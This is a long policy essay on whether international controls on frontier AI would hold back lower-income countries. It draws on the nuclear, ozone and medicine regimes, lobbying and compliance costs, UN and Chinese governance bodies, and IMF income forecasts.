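From 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group required most buyers to put all their nuclear facilities under inspection. India refused because of its weapons programme, so it couldn't buy enough uranium. By 2008 its reactors were running at about half their capacity. That September, under heavy American pressure, the group exempted India, which promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its pause on nuclear testing. Imported fuel helped bring the reactors to nearly 80% of capacity within about three years.

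The controls clearly reduced India's electricity supply, though not by much. India had about 4.1 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2008. Running it at 80% instead of 50% would have produced roughly 11 more terawatt-hours a year, or between 1% and 2% of the country's electricity at the time. India also learned to build its own reactors while it was shut out. Pakistan wanted a similar exemption and didn't get one, probably because the United States had less to gain from it.

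For most poorer countries, cost and grid size seem to have been much bigger obstacles to nuclear power than controls. Grid engineers usually want no single unit to supply more than about a tenth of a system's capacity, because the failure of a larger one could cause a blackout. A standard reactor produces about 1 gigawatt, so it needs a grid of at least 10 gigawatts, and Kenya's has a little over 3. Even rich countries with full access to the technology have found it expensive. The two newest reactors in the US state of Georgia cost more than $30 billion.

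Bangladesh, a member of the treaty, first planned a nuclear plant at Rooppur in the early 1960s, when it was still part of Pakistan. Builders poured the first concrete in 2017, after Russia had agreed to lend about 90% of the $12.65 billion cost. By then, Bangladesh had had the legal right to a reactor for decades before it secured a loan to build one. The Philippines found the money and finished a plant at Bataan in the 1980s for about $2 billion, but the government never switched it on because of doubts about its safety. These cases are not a systematic study, and some countries may never have asked for technology because they expected a refusal. Still, they suggest that even if exporters had refused nobody, Article IV would have changed little without funding.

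### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The first chemicals it covered included chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. Rich countries, which had done most of the damage, had to phase out the chemicals first.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* allowed developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person to delay their cuts by ten years. In the meantime, they could increase their use up to that level. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for nearly all purposes by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010. In terms of the earlier model of catching up, followers could keep rising while the leaders had to stop.

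Later rules also gave developing countries more time. Most have until 2045 to cut hydrofluorocarbons, newer refrigerants that warm the climate, to 20% of their starting level. A second group of developing countries, including India, has until 2047 to reach 15%. Rich countries must reach 15% by 2036.

A delay doesn't pay for new machinery, and many developing countries hesitated to join, so in 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, it covers "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of obeying the treaty. If a refrigerator factory in Accra needs $2 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, the fund can pay for the equipment but not for the factory itself. Rich countries contribute according to the scale that sets their UN dues, and the money must be additional to their other aid.

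Poorer countries also have real power over the fund. Seven developing countries and seven donors sit on its Executive Committee, and a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority of each group. A proposal backed by all seven donors and three developing countries would have more than two-thirds of the votes, but it would still fail because it lacked a majority of the developing countries.

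Perhaps the most valuable clause in the Montreal Protocol is in Article 5, which states that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations will depend on the finance and technology they receive. If the help is inadequate, a country that has done everything practicable can notify the secretariat, and the other members can't start proceedings against it before their next meeting. By contrast, the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't excuse a member from inspections on the grounds that it never received a reactor.

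Between 1991 and 2025, donors pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund and it paid out $3.90 billion, or about $110 million a year, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. That is small for such a large effort: the fund has approved projects in 144 countries. Countries that use very little of the controlled chemicals have received only about 8% of the approved money, and some of them object to how their needs are costed. At talks in July 2026, Cuba pointed out that small users bear higher fixed costs, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Even an island with few refrigerators needs trained technicians and customs officers.

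Donors have also become less generous. The Multilateral Fund had a record budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. An expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for the next three years, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the negotiations in Kigali. In November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat announced that members had settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier budgets. Australia and the United States had argued that the previous budget far exceeded what countries needed. *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), from the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, treats the unspent money as a missed opportunity. It is too early to tell whether the smaller budget will delay any country's cuts.

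Technology was harder to deliver than money. According to *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change*, rich members had promised to transfer the best substitutes on "fair and most favorable" terms, but private companies owned many of the patents. In the late 1990s, an informal group on obstacles to technology transfer had still not reached full agreement, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Report Of The Executive Committee*. The fund got around part of the problem by paying the patent owners. A 2025 Multilateral Fund report lists patents, designs and extra royalties among the costs the fund will cover for hydrofluorocarbons.

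Compliance has been very good. Developing countries have completely phased out CFCs and several other chemicals. The Environmental Investigation Agency, which has no reason to overstate their progress, found them ahead of schedule on the next group, hydrochlorofluorocarbons. Almost all members have met their first targets for hydrofluorocarbons, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Members did not suspend any country's trading rights until November 2025, when they suspended North Korea's.

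The fund was only one reason poorer countries joined the treaty and phased out CFCs. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave countries an economic reason to join. A refrigerator maker in a poor country would also have struggled to keep using CFCs once the big chemical companies had closed their plants. But without the fund, those pressures could have left poorer countries to pay the full cost of the change.

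### Medicines

TRIPS, the 1994 agreement on intellectual property, is one of the founding agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It requires members to grant patents in every field of technology, including medicines, for at least 20 years from application. Before TRIPS, many countries had allowed their companies to copy foreign drugs. India had refused patents on medicines themselves since the early 1970s, and its companies had become very good at finding other ways to make them.

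TRIPS applies the same patent rules to every member, but they cost importers of technology more than exporters. Developing countries accepted the agreement in the hope of better access to rich countries' markets, especially for clothing and farm goods. They also got extra time to comply. India had until 2005 to introduce patents on medicines, and the least developed countries currently have until 2033.

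That delay mattered for HIV. Combination treatment began to save lives in rich countries in 1996, but in 2000 it still cost more than $10,000 per patient a year. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year. By 2023 international buyers could get a better combination for less than $45 a year. A budget of $1 million would treat about 100 people for a year at the 2000 price, 2,900 at Cipla's price and 22,000 at the 2023 price.

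Getting low-priced medicines to patients took legal and financial help. In April 2001, after worldwide protests, drug companies dropped a lawsuit against South Africa over a law that made cheaper medicines easier to obtain. That November, WTO members declared in Doha that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health. They confirmed that a government could issue a compulsory licence, which lets another company make a patented drug without the owner's consent. Donors then paid for most of the HIV medicine in the poorest countries. In 2002 about 50,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were on treatment, and by 2024 more than 30 million people worldwide were, most of them Africans.

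It was a great success, but it came late. Deaths from AIDS kept rising until 2004, eight years after the treatment reached rich countries. It also relied on a temporary gap in the rules, since India could copy the drugs only until its extra time ran out. For countries with no drug industry, WTO members agreed in 2003 on a procedure for importing generics made under a compulsory licence. The procedure was so cumbersome that before COVID-19 countries completed only one purchase under it, in which Rwanda bought HIV drugs from a Canadian company.

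Lower-income countries that lacked both the capacity to make COVID-19 vaccines and the right to copy them got doses much later than rich countries. Some rich countries had ordered enough doses to vaccinate their populations several times over before anyone knew which vaccines would work. COVAX, the international programme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half, partly because India suspended exports from COVAX's main supplier for most of that year to vaccinate its own people. At the start of 2022, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than 10% in low-income countries.

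India and South Africa asked the WTO in October 2020 to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products. Members agreed on a much narrower measure in June 2022, when vaccines were no longer scarce. Even an earlier suspension might not have helped quickly. The American company Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but rivals still lacked its manufacturing know-how. A South African laboratory, Afrigen, copied the vaccine from public information by early 2022, though only in small quantities. Permission to copy did much more for HIV patients because chemists can often work out how to make a pill from a sample.

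### The ladder argument

These disputes are part of an older debate about whether rich countries keep poorer ones from developing the way they did. The economist Ha-Joon Chang argues that they do in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002). He finds that Britain and the United States protected their young industries with tariffs and subsidies while they were developing, and later pressed poorer countries not to do the same. The title comes from Friedrich List, a nineteenth-century German economist who accused Britain of kicking away the ladder it had climbed. Chang also thinks that strong intellectual property rights are not essential early in a country's development.

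In a review of *Kicking Away the Ladder*, Douglas Irwin (2004) objects that rich countries may have grown in spite of their tariffs. The United States also had high literacy, secure property and a huge internal market. The book covers countries that succeeded but not those that tried the same policies and failed, which Irwin compares to studying smoking only among people who lived to old age. He adds that trade rules do little to prevent poorer countries from protecting their industries, and that many gave up protection because it had worked badly.

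The objection is strong on tariffs but weaker on medicines, because Indian drug companies clearly learned by copying, and TRIPS removed their right to copy new drugs after 2005. Even so, many other countries also had no patents on medicines and never built an industry like India's. Copying helped India, which already had chemists, factories and a large market.

The leading AI companies similarly relied on published research, chips that almost anyone could buy, and huge amounts of text that they often collected without asking its owners. A treaty that denied these to latecomers would close off a route that the leaders had used. But most countries had access to the same resources before the American chip restrictions of 2022, and very few made much progress in AI.

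### How well the comparisons fit AI

Four differences decide how much of this history carries over.

| | Nuclear technology | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | Uranium and plutonium | Tonnes made and traded | Doses and factories | Chips, but not copies of a model |
| Cost of one more copy | Very high | Moderate | Low for most pills | Almost nothing for the file, more to run it |
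| Range of uses | Power, weapons, some medicine and research | Mainly cooling, foams and solvents | One or a few diseases | A large share of office work and research |
| Substitutes | Other sources of electricity | Other chemicals | Sometimes another drug | Older or smaller models |

The ozone comparison depends on having good substitutes. A refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food just as cold, so a country that gave up CFCs lost little except the cost of changing over, which accountants could calculate. Nobody could calculate what a country would lose by giving up frontier AI, because the loss would include inventions and businesses that never came to exist. The comparison works better for a treaty that limited only the training of new models, because older models are quite good substitutes in uses such as tutoring.

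The Multilateral Fund was also small compared with the cost of AI computing. Everything it paid out in its first 35 years would buy about 130,000 advanced AI chips at $30,000 each, not counting buildings or electricity. That is less than half of what one company could have bought in two years with a national authorisation under the American diffusion rule.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can copy them for free, which makes AI more like HIV drugs than like vaccines. A hospital in Lusaka can download the model and use it without the developer's know-how. The difficulty is getting the weights released, because the owner of a closed model can keep it secret indefinitely, whereas a drug company has to publish its invention to get a patent, and others may copy the drug when the patent expires. Delay also does more harm with AI than with HIV drugs. An HIV drug from 2001 still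 worked in 2010, but a model from nine years ago is nearly useless, so a delay as long as the one for HIV drugs would amount to permanent exclusion from each generation of models. In that respect AI is closer to the vaccines, which were worth most in the first year.

### Whether non-proliferation is the wrong model

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear comparison for three reasons. AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. It also has no ingredient that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them, Chinese companies may learn to make equally good ones, and better algorithms let developers use fewer. Finally, even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI grows gradually. The essay calls the nuclear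 regime "essentially an export cartel", and a cartel fails if customers can get the product elsewhere. It favours building instead on bodies that set common standards, such as the one for civil aviation.

Open-weight models support this case, because buyers who can download a model only a few months behind the frontier have much less reason to accept a cartel's terms.

The nuclear regime looked hopeless at first. The early treaty had poor verification, and several countries with weapons programmes stayed outside it. After India's test, the CIA thought that ten more countries had the means and the motive to build a bomb. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea built one, as Bunk recounts, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Export controls were part of the reason, but the United States and the Soviet Union also protected allies that gave up the bomb, so those allies needed it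 less. An AI regime might likewise hold better if it gave countries a reason to stay in, such as protection against cyberattacks.

Advanced AI chips are in one respect easier to control than uranium, because very few companies can make them, while many countries mine uranium. Inspectors can count chips but not copies of a trained model, so a regime modelled on the nuclear one could do more to control who trains a frontier model than who has a copy of it.

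AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence, if it came, might work more like the bomb and give its creator a lasting lead. Its doubts about more immediate dangers have also become less convincing in cybersecurity. In 2025 it was reasonable to describe AI as a general tool rather than a weapon in itself, but Project Glasswing's findings in 2026 make that harder to maintain. The danger is now more real, yet controls can still delay it only briefly because open-weight models are not far behind.

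Latecomers could lose out whether the nuclear model fits AI well or badly. The better it fits, the more effectively a treaty could keep them out of frontier training. If it fits badly, smugglers and governments on good terms with exporters will get round the rules, which will mainly burden buyers who obey them, such as a university in Accra that waits months for a licence.

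## Who writes the rules

Developing countries have real power over the ozone fund, but buyers of nuclear technology had no vote on the exporters' guidelines. The first half of premise 4 is that AI resembles the nuclear case, with the leading countries writing rules that everyone else must follow.

That claim can mean that leading companies shape safety rules to serve their own profits (regulatory capture). It can mean that officials depend on those companies for expertise, because few other people understand frontier models in detail. Or it can mean that the countries affected by a rule have no vote on it.

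These claims need different evidence. To show capture, critics have to find a rule that helped the companies, harmed the public, and would probably not have been chosen without the companies' influence. A company's support for a law doesn't prove capture, because a law can benefit both the company and the public. To show dependence, critics have to find out where officials get their facts and whether anyone can check them. Exclusion is the easiest to document, since that mostly means counting seats, but a seat gives little influence if the body makes no decisions. The June 2026 order shows why the claims need to be separated. No foreign government had a say in it, yet Anthropic, the company it affected most directly, opposed it.

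### What the companies asked for

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues get attention, 13 mentioned direct advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The experts mainly feared that industry would get weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that overemphasized some goals. People in poorer countries have nearly the opposite fear, that companies want strict rules to keep others out. Seventeen interviews can't show how often companies succeed.

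OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in American politics, counted 648 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023. OpenAI's lobbying budget rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million over the same period. These figures don't show which policies the companies wanted.

AI companies' positions on actual laws are more informative. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring safety testing for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that relies mostly on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it, and several industry associations opposed it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the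 governor got that maximum cut to $1 million before the law took effect.

The stricter version lost each time, as most of the industry wanted. This is consistent with regulatory capture that weakens the rules, but the governors may just have found the arguments against the stricter versions convincing.

OpenAI's position has moved the same way. In 2023 Sam Altman proposed that the US government license the most capable models, and said the rules shouldn't burden small companies. In 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". If OpenAI proposed licensing to keep rivals out, it gave up that plan within two years.

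Companies and their investors now fund both sides of the argument over strict AI laws. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund of more than $100 million in 2025 to oppose candidates who favour such laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. American law bars foreign nationals from donating to election campaigns, so a software company in Nairobi can't fund either side.

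Export rules matter more to lower-income countries than Californian disclosure rules, and companies' positions on them match their commercial interests. Nvidia, which sells chips, attacked the diffusion rule of January 2025. Anthropic, which competes with companies that would use those chips, supported it. In April 2025 Anthropic asked the government to lower the number of chips that buyers in the middle group could import without a licence, then about 1,700, because smugglers could exploit the exemption. It also wanted countries with secure data centres to be allowed more chips than their quotas. A month earlier, OpenAI had suggested that the United States and its close allies consider banning models made in China. Teams in Kenya and Uganda build on open weights from Chinese developers that would lose customers under such a ban.

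The 1,700-chip exemption did more than any other part of the diffusion rule to protect small buyers in poor countries, so Anthropic's request is the nearest thing in this record to a frontier developer asking for a rule that would hold latecomers back. But smuggling is a real problem, and someone with no models to sell could have made the same proposal. The government withdrew the rule two weeks later, which benefited Nvidia.

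### What compliance costs a small company

The American state laws don't fit well with another version of the capture argument, that safety laws protect large companies because small ones can't afford to comply. California's law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties, such as publishing a full safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York also adopted a $500 million revenue threshold.

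At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $208 million. A developer in Lagos would have no duties under California's law until it spent that much, and even then it would only have to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was well below the law's $500 million threshold. The Indian companies most likely to pay for a frontier model, such as Tata and Reliance, have far more revenue than that, but they can easily afford to comply.

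European rules are more of a burden. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based. It puts the heaviest duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

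Suppose a company in Nairobi sells a hiring tool to European customers for €300,000 a year. The lower set-up cost would equal 64% of its annual European sales, compared with 0.6% for a company with €30 million in sales. The law lets the smallest firms use a simplified system, which should reduce the difference. A start-up in Lisbon faces most of the same costs, so the burden depends more on a company's size than on its nationality. However, a company from outside the EU also has to appoint a representative there.

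None of this applies to a company that sells only in Kenya. The high-risk rules are also not yet in force, because the EU has deferred them by 16 months (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Teams that adapt open general-purpose models are unlikely to take on the original developer's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, those duties normally apply only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Training on HelpMum's 36,000 questions and answers takes far less.

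### Where officials get their knowledge

There is stronger evidence that governments depend on companies for knowledge. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, gets early access to frontier models through voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tanner and colleagues report that people at a Brookings forum in July 2026 complained that outsiders see little of how the companies manage risk internally beyond the documents the companies choose to publish. Brookings discloses that it receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and says the money doesn't influence its findings. Still, major sources of AI expertise with no ties to the industry are hard to find.

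Government dependence on company researchers doesn't always help the company concerned. In June the US government acted on a finding by Amazon's researchers, which led to an order that Anthropic fought. Anthropic's own tests and its new classifier then formed part of the case for lifting the order.

International meetings increasingly include technology companies. France invited the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to lunch with G7 leaders in June. In July the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, helped launch a commission whose about 44 members include the presidents of countries such as Rwanda and Namibia and the chief executives of Nvidia and Amazon. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked for industry to take part in the UN's AI talks "on equal footing with governments", which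 would give a company such as Google the same standing as a lower-income country such as Malawi.

The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of civil society groups in the Global South, complains in its submission *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that a "pro-industry approach" tends to dominate debates on AI safety. This is the coalition's opinion, but the invitations give it some support.

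The UN's scientific panel partly addresses this dependence. Its members come from all five UN regions, and one of its two chairs is Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. A government without its own testing centre can use the panel's reports to check what companies claim. However, the panel has a three-year remit, and its chairs decided not to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. Governments that use the reports still have to work out for themselves which rules to ask for.

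### Who has a seat

The most quoted figure on exclusion, the 118 countries outside the major AI governance efforts, also appears in *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body. Only seven countries had joined every effort it sampled. These figures are less striking than they look because the sample left out the UN's own work, in which every member state can take part, and included a statement by G7 ministers, so only G7 countries could have joined everything. The sample also predates the UN's AI talks and China's new organisation.

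Africa's share of seats varies a lot from one body to another.

| Body or agreement | Members | From Africa | African share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 | 54 | 28% |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, summer 2026 | 37 | 13 | 35% |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 3 | About 10% |
| Network of AI safety institutes, at its launch in 2024 | 10, including the EU | 1 | 10% |
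| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| G7 | 7 countries | 0 | 0% |

Africa has almost a fifth of the world's people but only a small share of the seats in bodies that began with rich countries. Kenya's seat in the network of safety institutes seems to have made a difference. In 2025 the network tested how well AI safeguards work in ten languages, including Kiswahili. The tests did not cover Hausa or Amharic, which each have tens of millions of speakers but no government in the network to argue for them.

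Unequal influence over technical standards is harder to see from outside. At the International Organization for Standardization, each participating country has one vote. But experts write the drafts over several years of meetings, and many of them work for large companies that pay for their time. A country that can't send experts votes on a text that others have already written. A committee of European standards bodies, with no African member countries, writes the standards that will count as proof of compliance with the EU's AI Act. The company in Nairobi with the hiring tool would have to meet those standards or find its own way to prove compliance.

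The bodies that include nearly every country have very little power. At the AI summit India hosted in Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries signed a declaration. According to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026), the declaration contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI. The controls that have cut off chips or models came mainly from the US Commerce Department, where Germany, Japan and Malawi all have no vote. Rich allies still fared much better than poor countries under those controls, as they did under the diffusion rule.

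### What lower-income governments ask for

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, and delegations from 163 countries. Some people at the Brookings forum saw it as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion too abstract.

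The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions in advance. Tanner and colleagues and IT-Online both report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building means developing the skills, institutions and infrastructure to use and govern AI.

This finding is only weak evidence that poorer countries care more about access than about risk. The "governments" group includes rich countries, and if every UN member had sent one submission, governments would still have supplied only about 13% of the total. Ranking something second also doesn't mean opposing it, and a country may want capacity partly to make AI safer. For example, many health ministries have no one trained to test a hospital's AI system.

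The G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered in Geneva for more than 130 countries, is the best account of what developing countries collectively want. It calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The group asked the UN to make capacity-building permanent, find voluntary funding for it, use the Dialogue to match countries with practical help, and coordinate its own agencies better. It endorsed safety and human oversight in one paragraph near the end, adding that countries need support to put them into practice. The group neither asked for limits on frontier AI nor rejected them.

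The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls for developing countries to take part in setting AI standards, safety approaches and evaluation methods. The centre, a research organisation in Geneva that developing countries run together, also wants them to control how others use their national data, and wants the transfer of AI technology to be mandatory. It asks for "interoperability, not uniformity", so that each country can regulate in its own way.

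Many of these statements express a wish for freedom to regulate. The G77 calls it "policy space", and India's foreign minister made a similar point at the UN about each nation's right to develop its own models. In the model of catching up, a common ceiling helped followers more than any other rule, but it works only if everyone accepts the same limit. A single exporter, however, can impose denial alone. If lower-income countries insist on complete freedom over their own models, they make a ceiling harder to agree on and leave exporters free to keep acting alone, a problem the statements don't address.

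The Dialogue's results were modest. The co-chairs found four areas of emerging agreement. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises these as AI's promise for development, the need to narrow capacity divides, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for cooperation. None of the four would restrict a frontier developer. The General Assembly has provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

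### Where they disagree

In September 2026, AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN's annual debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). G77 foreign ministers met the same week and repeated their general demand for more voice and representation for developing countries at the UN in their *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), but their leaders' speeches on AI had much less in common.

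Türkiye's president wanted a UN convention, and Pakistan's foreign minister was willing to consider a slower pace if it didn't become gatekeeping. Nigeria's vice-president came close to rejecting the whole approach, saying "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" in a speech that Jahangir and Hendrix quote. Argentina's president promised not to regulate in advance and to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents. These four governments would struggle to agree on whether a treaty should impose any limits.

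Others cared mainly about their place in the supply chain. South Africa's foreign minister said that Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules, and linked this to processing more of its minerals at home. The Congolese foreign minister told the Security Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of other people's technology, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Bangladesh's prime minister asked for affordable access, skills and technology transfer.

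These positions follow each country's interests fairly closely. The Congo and South Africa have minerals to bargain with, while Bangladesh has little that AI companies need. India can hope to build its own models, so it has more to lose from a limit on training than Bangladesh does.

Civil society groups in these countries don't always agree with their governments. The Global Digital Justice Forum wants binding global baselines for assessing technology, which Nigeria's government might well resist. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* reports that the two coalitions also blamed "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" for dominating AI. The G77 would find it awkward to adopt that wording, since it speaks jointly with China.

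### China's organisation

China is unusual in being a leader in AI that also claims to speak for the countries left behind. In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and what the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as a thirteen-point plan for AI development and governance. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members after eight more joined, nearly all of them lower-income countries.

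Participants at the Brookings forum called the organisation more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said, wrongly, that it had few African members. SESEC lists 13 African countries, including Kenya, Ethiopia and South Africa, though not Nigeria, Egypt or the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

They had a better case on commitments. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published by India's World, reports that President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. That averages fewer than eight places a year for each of roughly 130 lower-income countries. Veronika Blablová, one of three experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO has so far mostly formalised what China was already doing with individual countries.

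China also gains from the organisation. Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* quotes an analyst who expects it to give China a "first-mover advantage" in emerging AI markets by helping Chinese firms find customers and partners. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through models and infrastructure than through official documents. For example, a ministry that builds its services on Qwen will tend to adopt the safety tests and data formats that come with it. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 worries that the organisation will make state control of information seem normal.

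The organisation has not said it will limit frontier AI. Its members get training and possibly technology without giving anything up, which helps explain why so many joined. Whether they also get real power depends on how the council makes decisions. SESEC says the organisation was still working out its leadership and governance after the signing. China was the first of the 38 founding members to approve the agreement, and its legislature did so only in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). If the other members could outvote China on, say, whether Chinese developers must keep releasing open weights, they would have a power that no American-led group gives them. China has little reason to agree to that, especially if it is considering limits on exports of its own best models.

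Many governments avoid choosing between the United States and China. Kazakhstan belongs to both China's organisation and the American-led Pax Silica, and Kenya belongs to both China's organisation and the network of safety institutes. India is in Pax Silica and is the only founding member of the BRICS group of emerging economies that stayed out of China's organisation, but Indian companies use Chinese open-weight models to save money. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the choice between proprietary American systems and open Chinese ones as difficult for many countries, and most of them seem to be using both while they can.

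### What a vote might change

Premise 4 also depends on what lower-income countries would change if they had a vote. They are too divided for anyone to say whether their rules would limit frontier AI more or less than the leaders' rules. Nigeria and Argentina would probably vote for fewer limits, and Türkiye for more.

Lower-income countries' votes would be easier to predict on narrower points. Almost any group of them would want small purchases of chips to stay free of licences, so they would have opposed Anthropic's request in 2025. They would want tests in their own languages. They would also ask for money and training, as developing countries did when they negotiated the ozone fund.

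They would probably also want protection against sudden cut-offs like the one in June 2026, when foreign customers got no notice. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called in Geneva for "locked-in access" for developing countries. At its simplest, a government could promise to give foreign hospitals, schools and banks six months' notice before it orders a company to withdraw a model they already use. The leaders would give up very little by making this promise, since it would still allow an emergency order against a new and dangerous model.

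## What lower-income countries stand to lose without controls

A vote on the rules and notice of cut-offs would make controls less harmful to latecomers. But people who favour controls also make a more basic objection, that the four-premise argument compares controls with an imagined fair race. If an uncontrolled race would leave Malawi even further behind, a treaty that held back the leaders could be better for Malawi.

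*Silicon states*, a note from the United Nations Development Programme, warns that a zero-sum "AI arms race" could have this effect. Such a race is more likely than a treaty at present. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies through an international agreement, and that China can't accept inspections of confidential model weights. It thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than cooperating.

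If lower-income countries resist limits now, they could end up with harsher ones later. The great powers might write those rules in an emergency, and lower-income countries would probably have little say in them. A race without a treaty wouldn't guarantee them access, since one government could still block chip sales and companies could keep their best models for selected partners.

### Forecasts of the income gap

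Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, estimate how AI could affect income gaps, using a model of the world economy from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They assume a boost to productivity in a benchmark country and scale it for each region:

regional boost = benchmark boost × (preparedness × exposure, relative to the benchmark country) × access

Exposure is the share of jobs that involve many tasks AI can do. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The United States scores 0.77 on it, and the low-income group scores about 0.35. Access is 1 if a region can get AI technology freely.

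Economists disagree about the size of the boost. Cerutti and colleagues cite two studies that put the productivity gain over ten years at 0.7% and 6.8%, so they modeled a low case, with a gain of 1.5% in the United States, and a high case, with 4.3%. GDP rises by more than productivity because companies also invest more.

| Region | GDP gain after ten years, low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
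| EU and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging economies in Asia | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income group | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Rest of the world | 0.7% | 2.2% |

The low-income group contains eight countries, including Bangladesh, Nigeria and Senegal, which the World Bank classifies as lower-middle-income. Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are in the "rest of the world" group, for which the model uses the low-income group's exposure and preparedness.

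Every region gains, but the gap widens even with unrestricted access. In the high case, the ratio of American GDP to the low-income group's rises by 2.6% over ten years. A poorer country could offset this small change by growing about a quarter of a percentage point faster each year.

Cerutti and colleagues also tested what would happen if export restrictions halved access for low-income countries and for emerging economies other than China. GDP in those countries would be about 1 percentage point lower after ten years. The gap between American and low-income gains would grow from 2.7 points to roughly 3.7, so nearly three-quarters of the larger gap would exist without any restriction. The halving is an assumption, and a real control could do more or less damage.

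These results support the claim that the gap would widen without controls, but they don't show that controls would help. Suppose a worldwide slowdown moved every region from the high case to the low one. The difference between the American and low-income gains would shrink from 2.7 points to 0.9, leaving people in the low-income group slightly closer to Americans in income, but the group would miss out on 1.8% of GDP.

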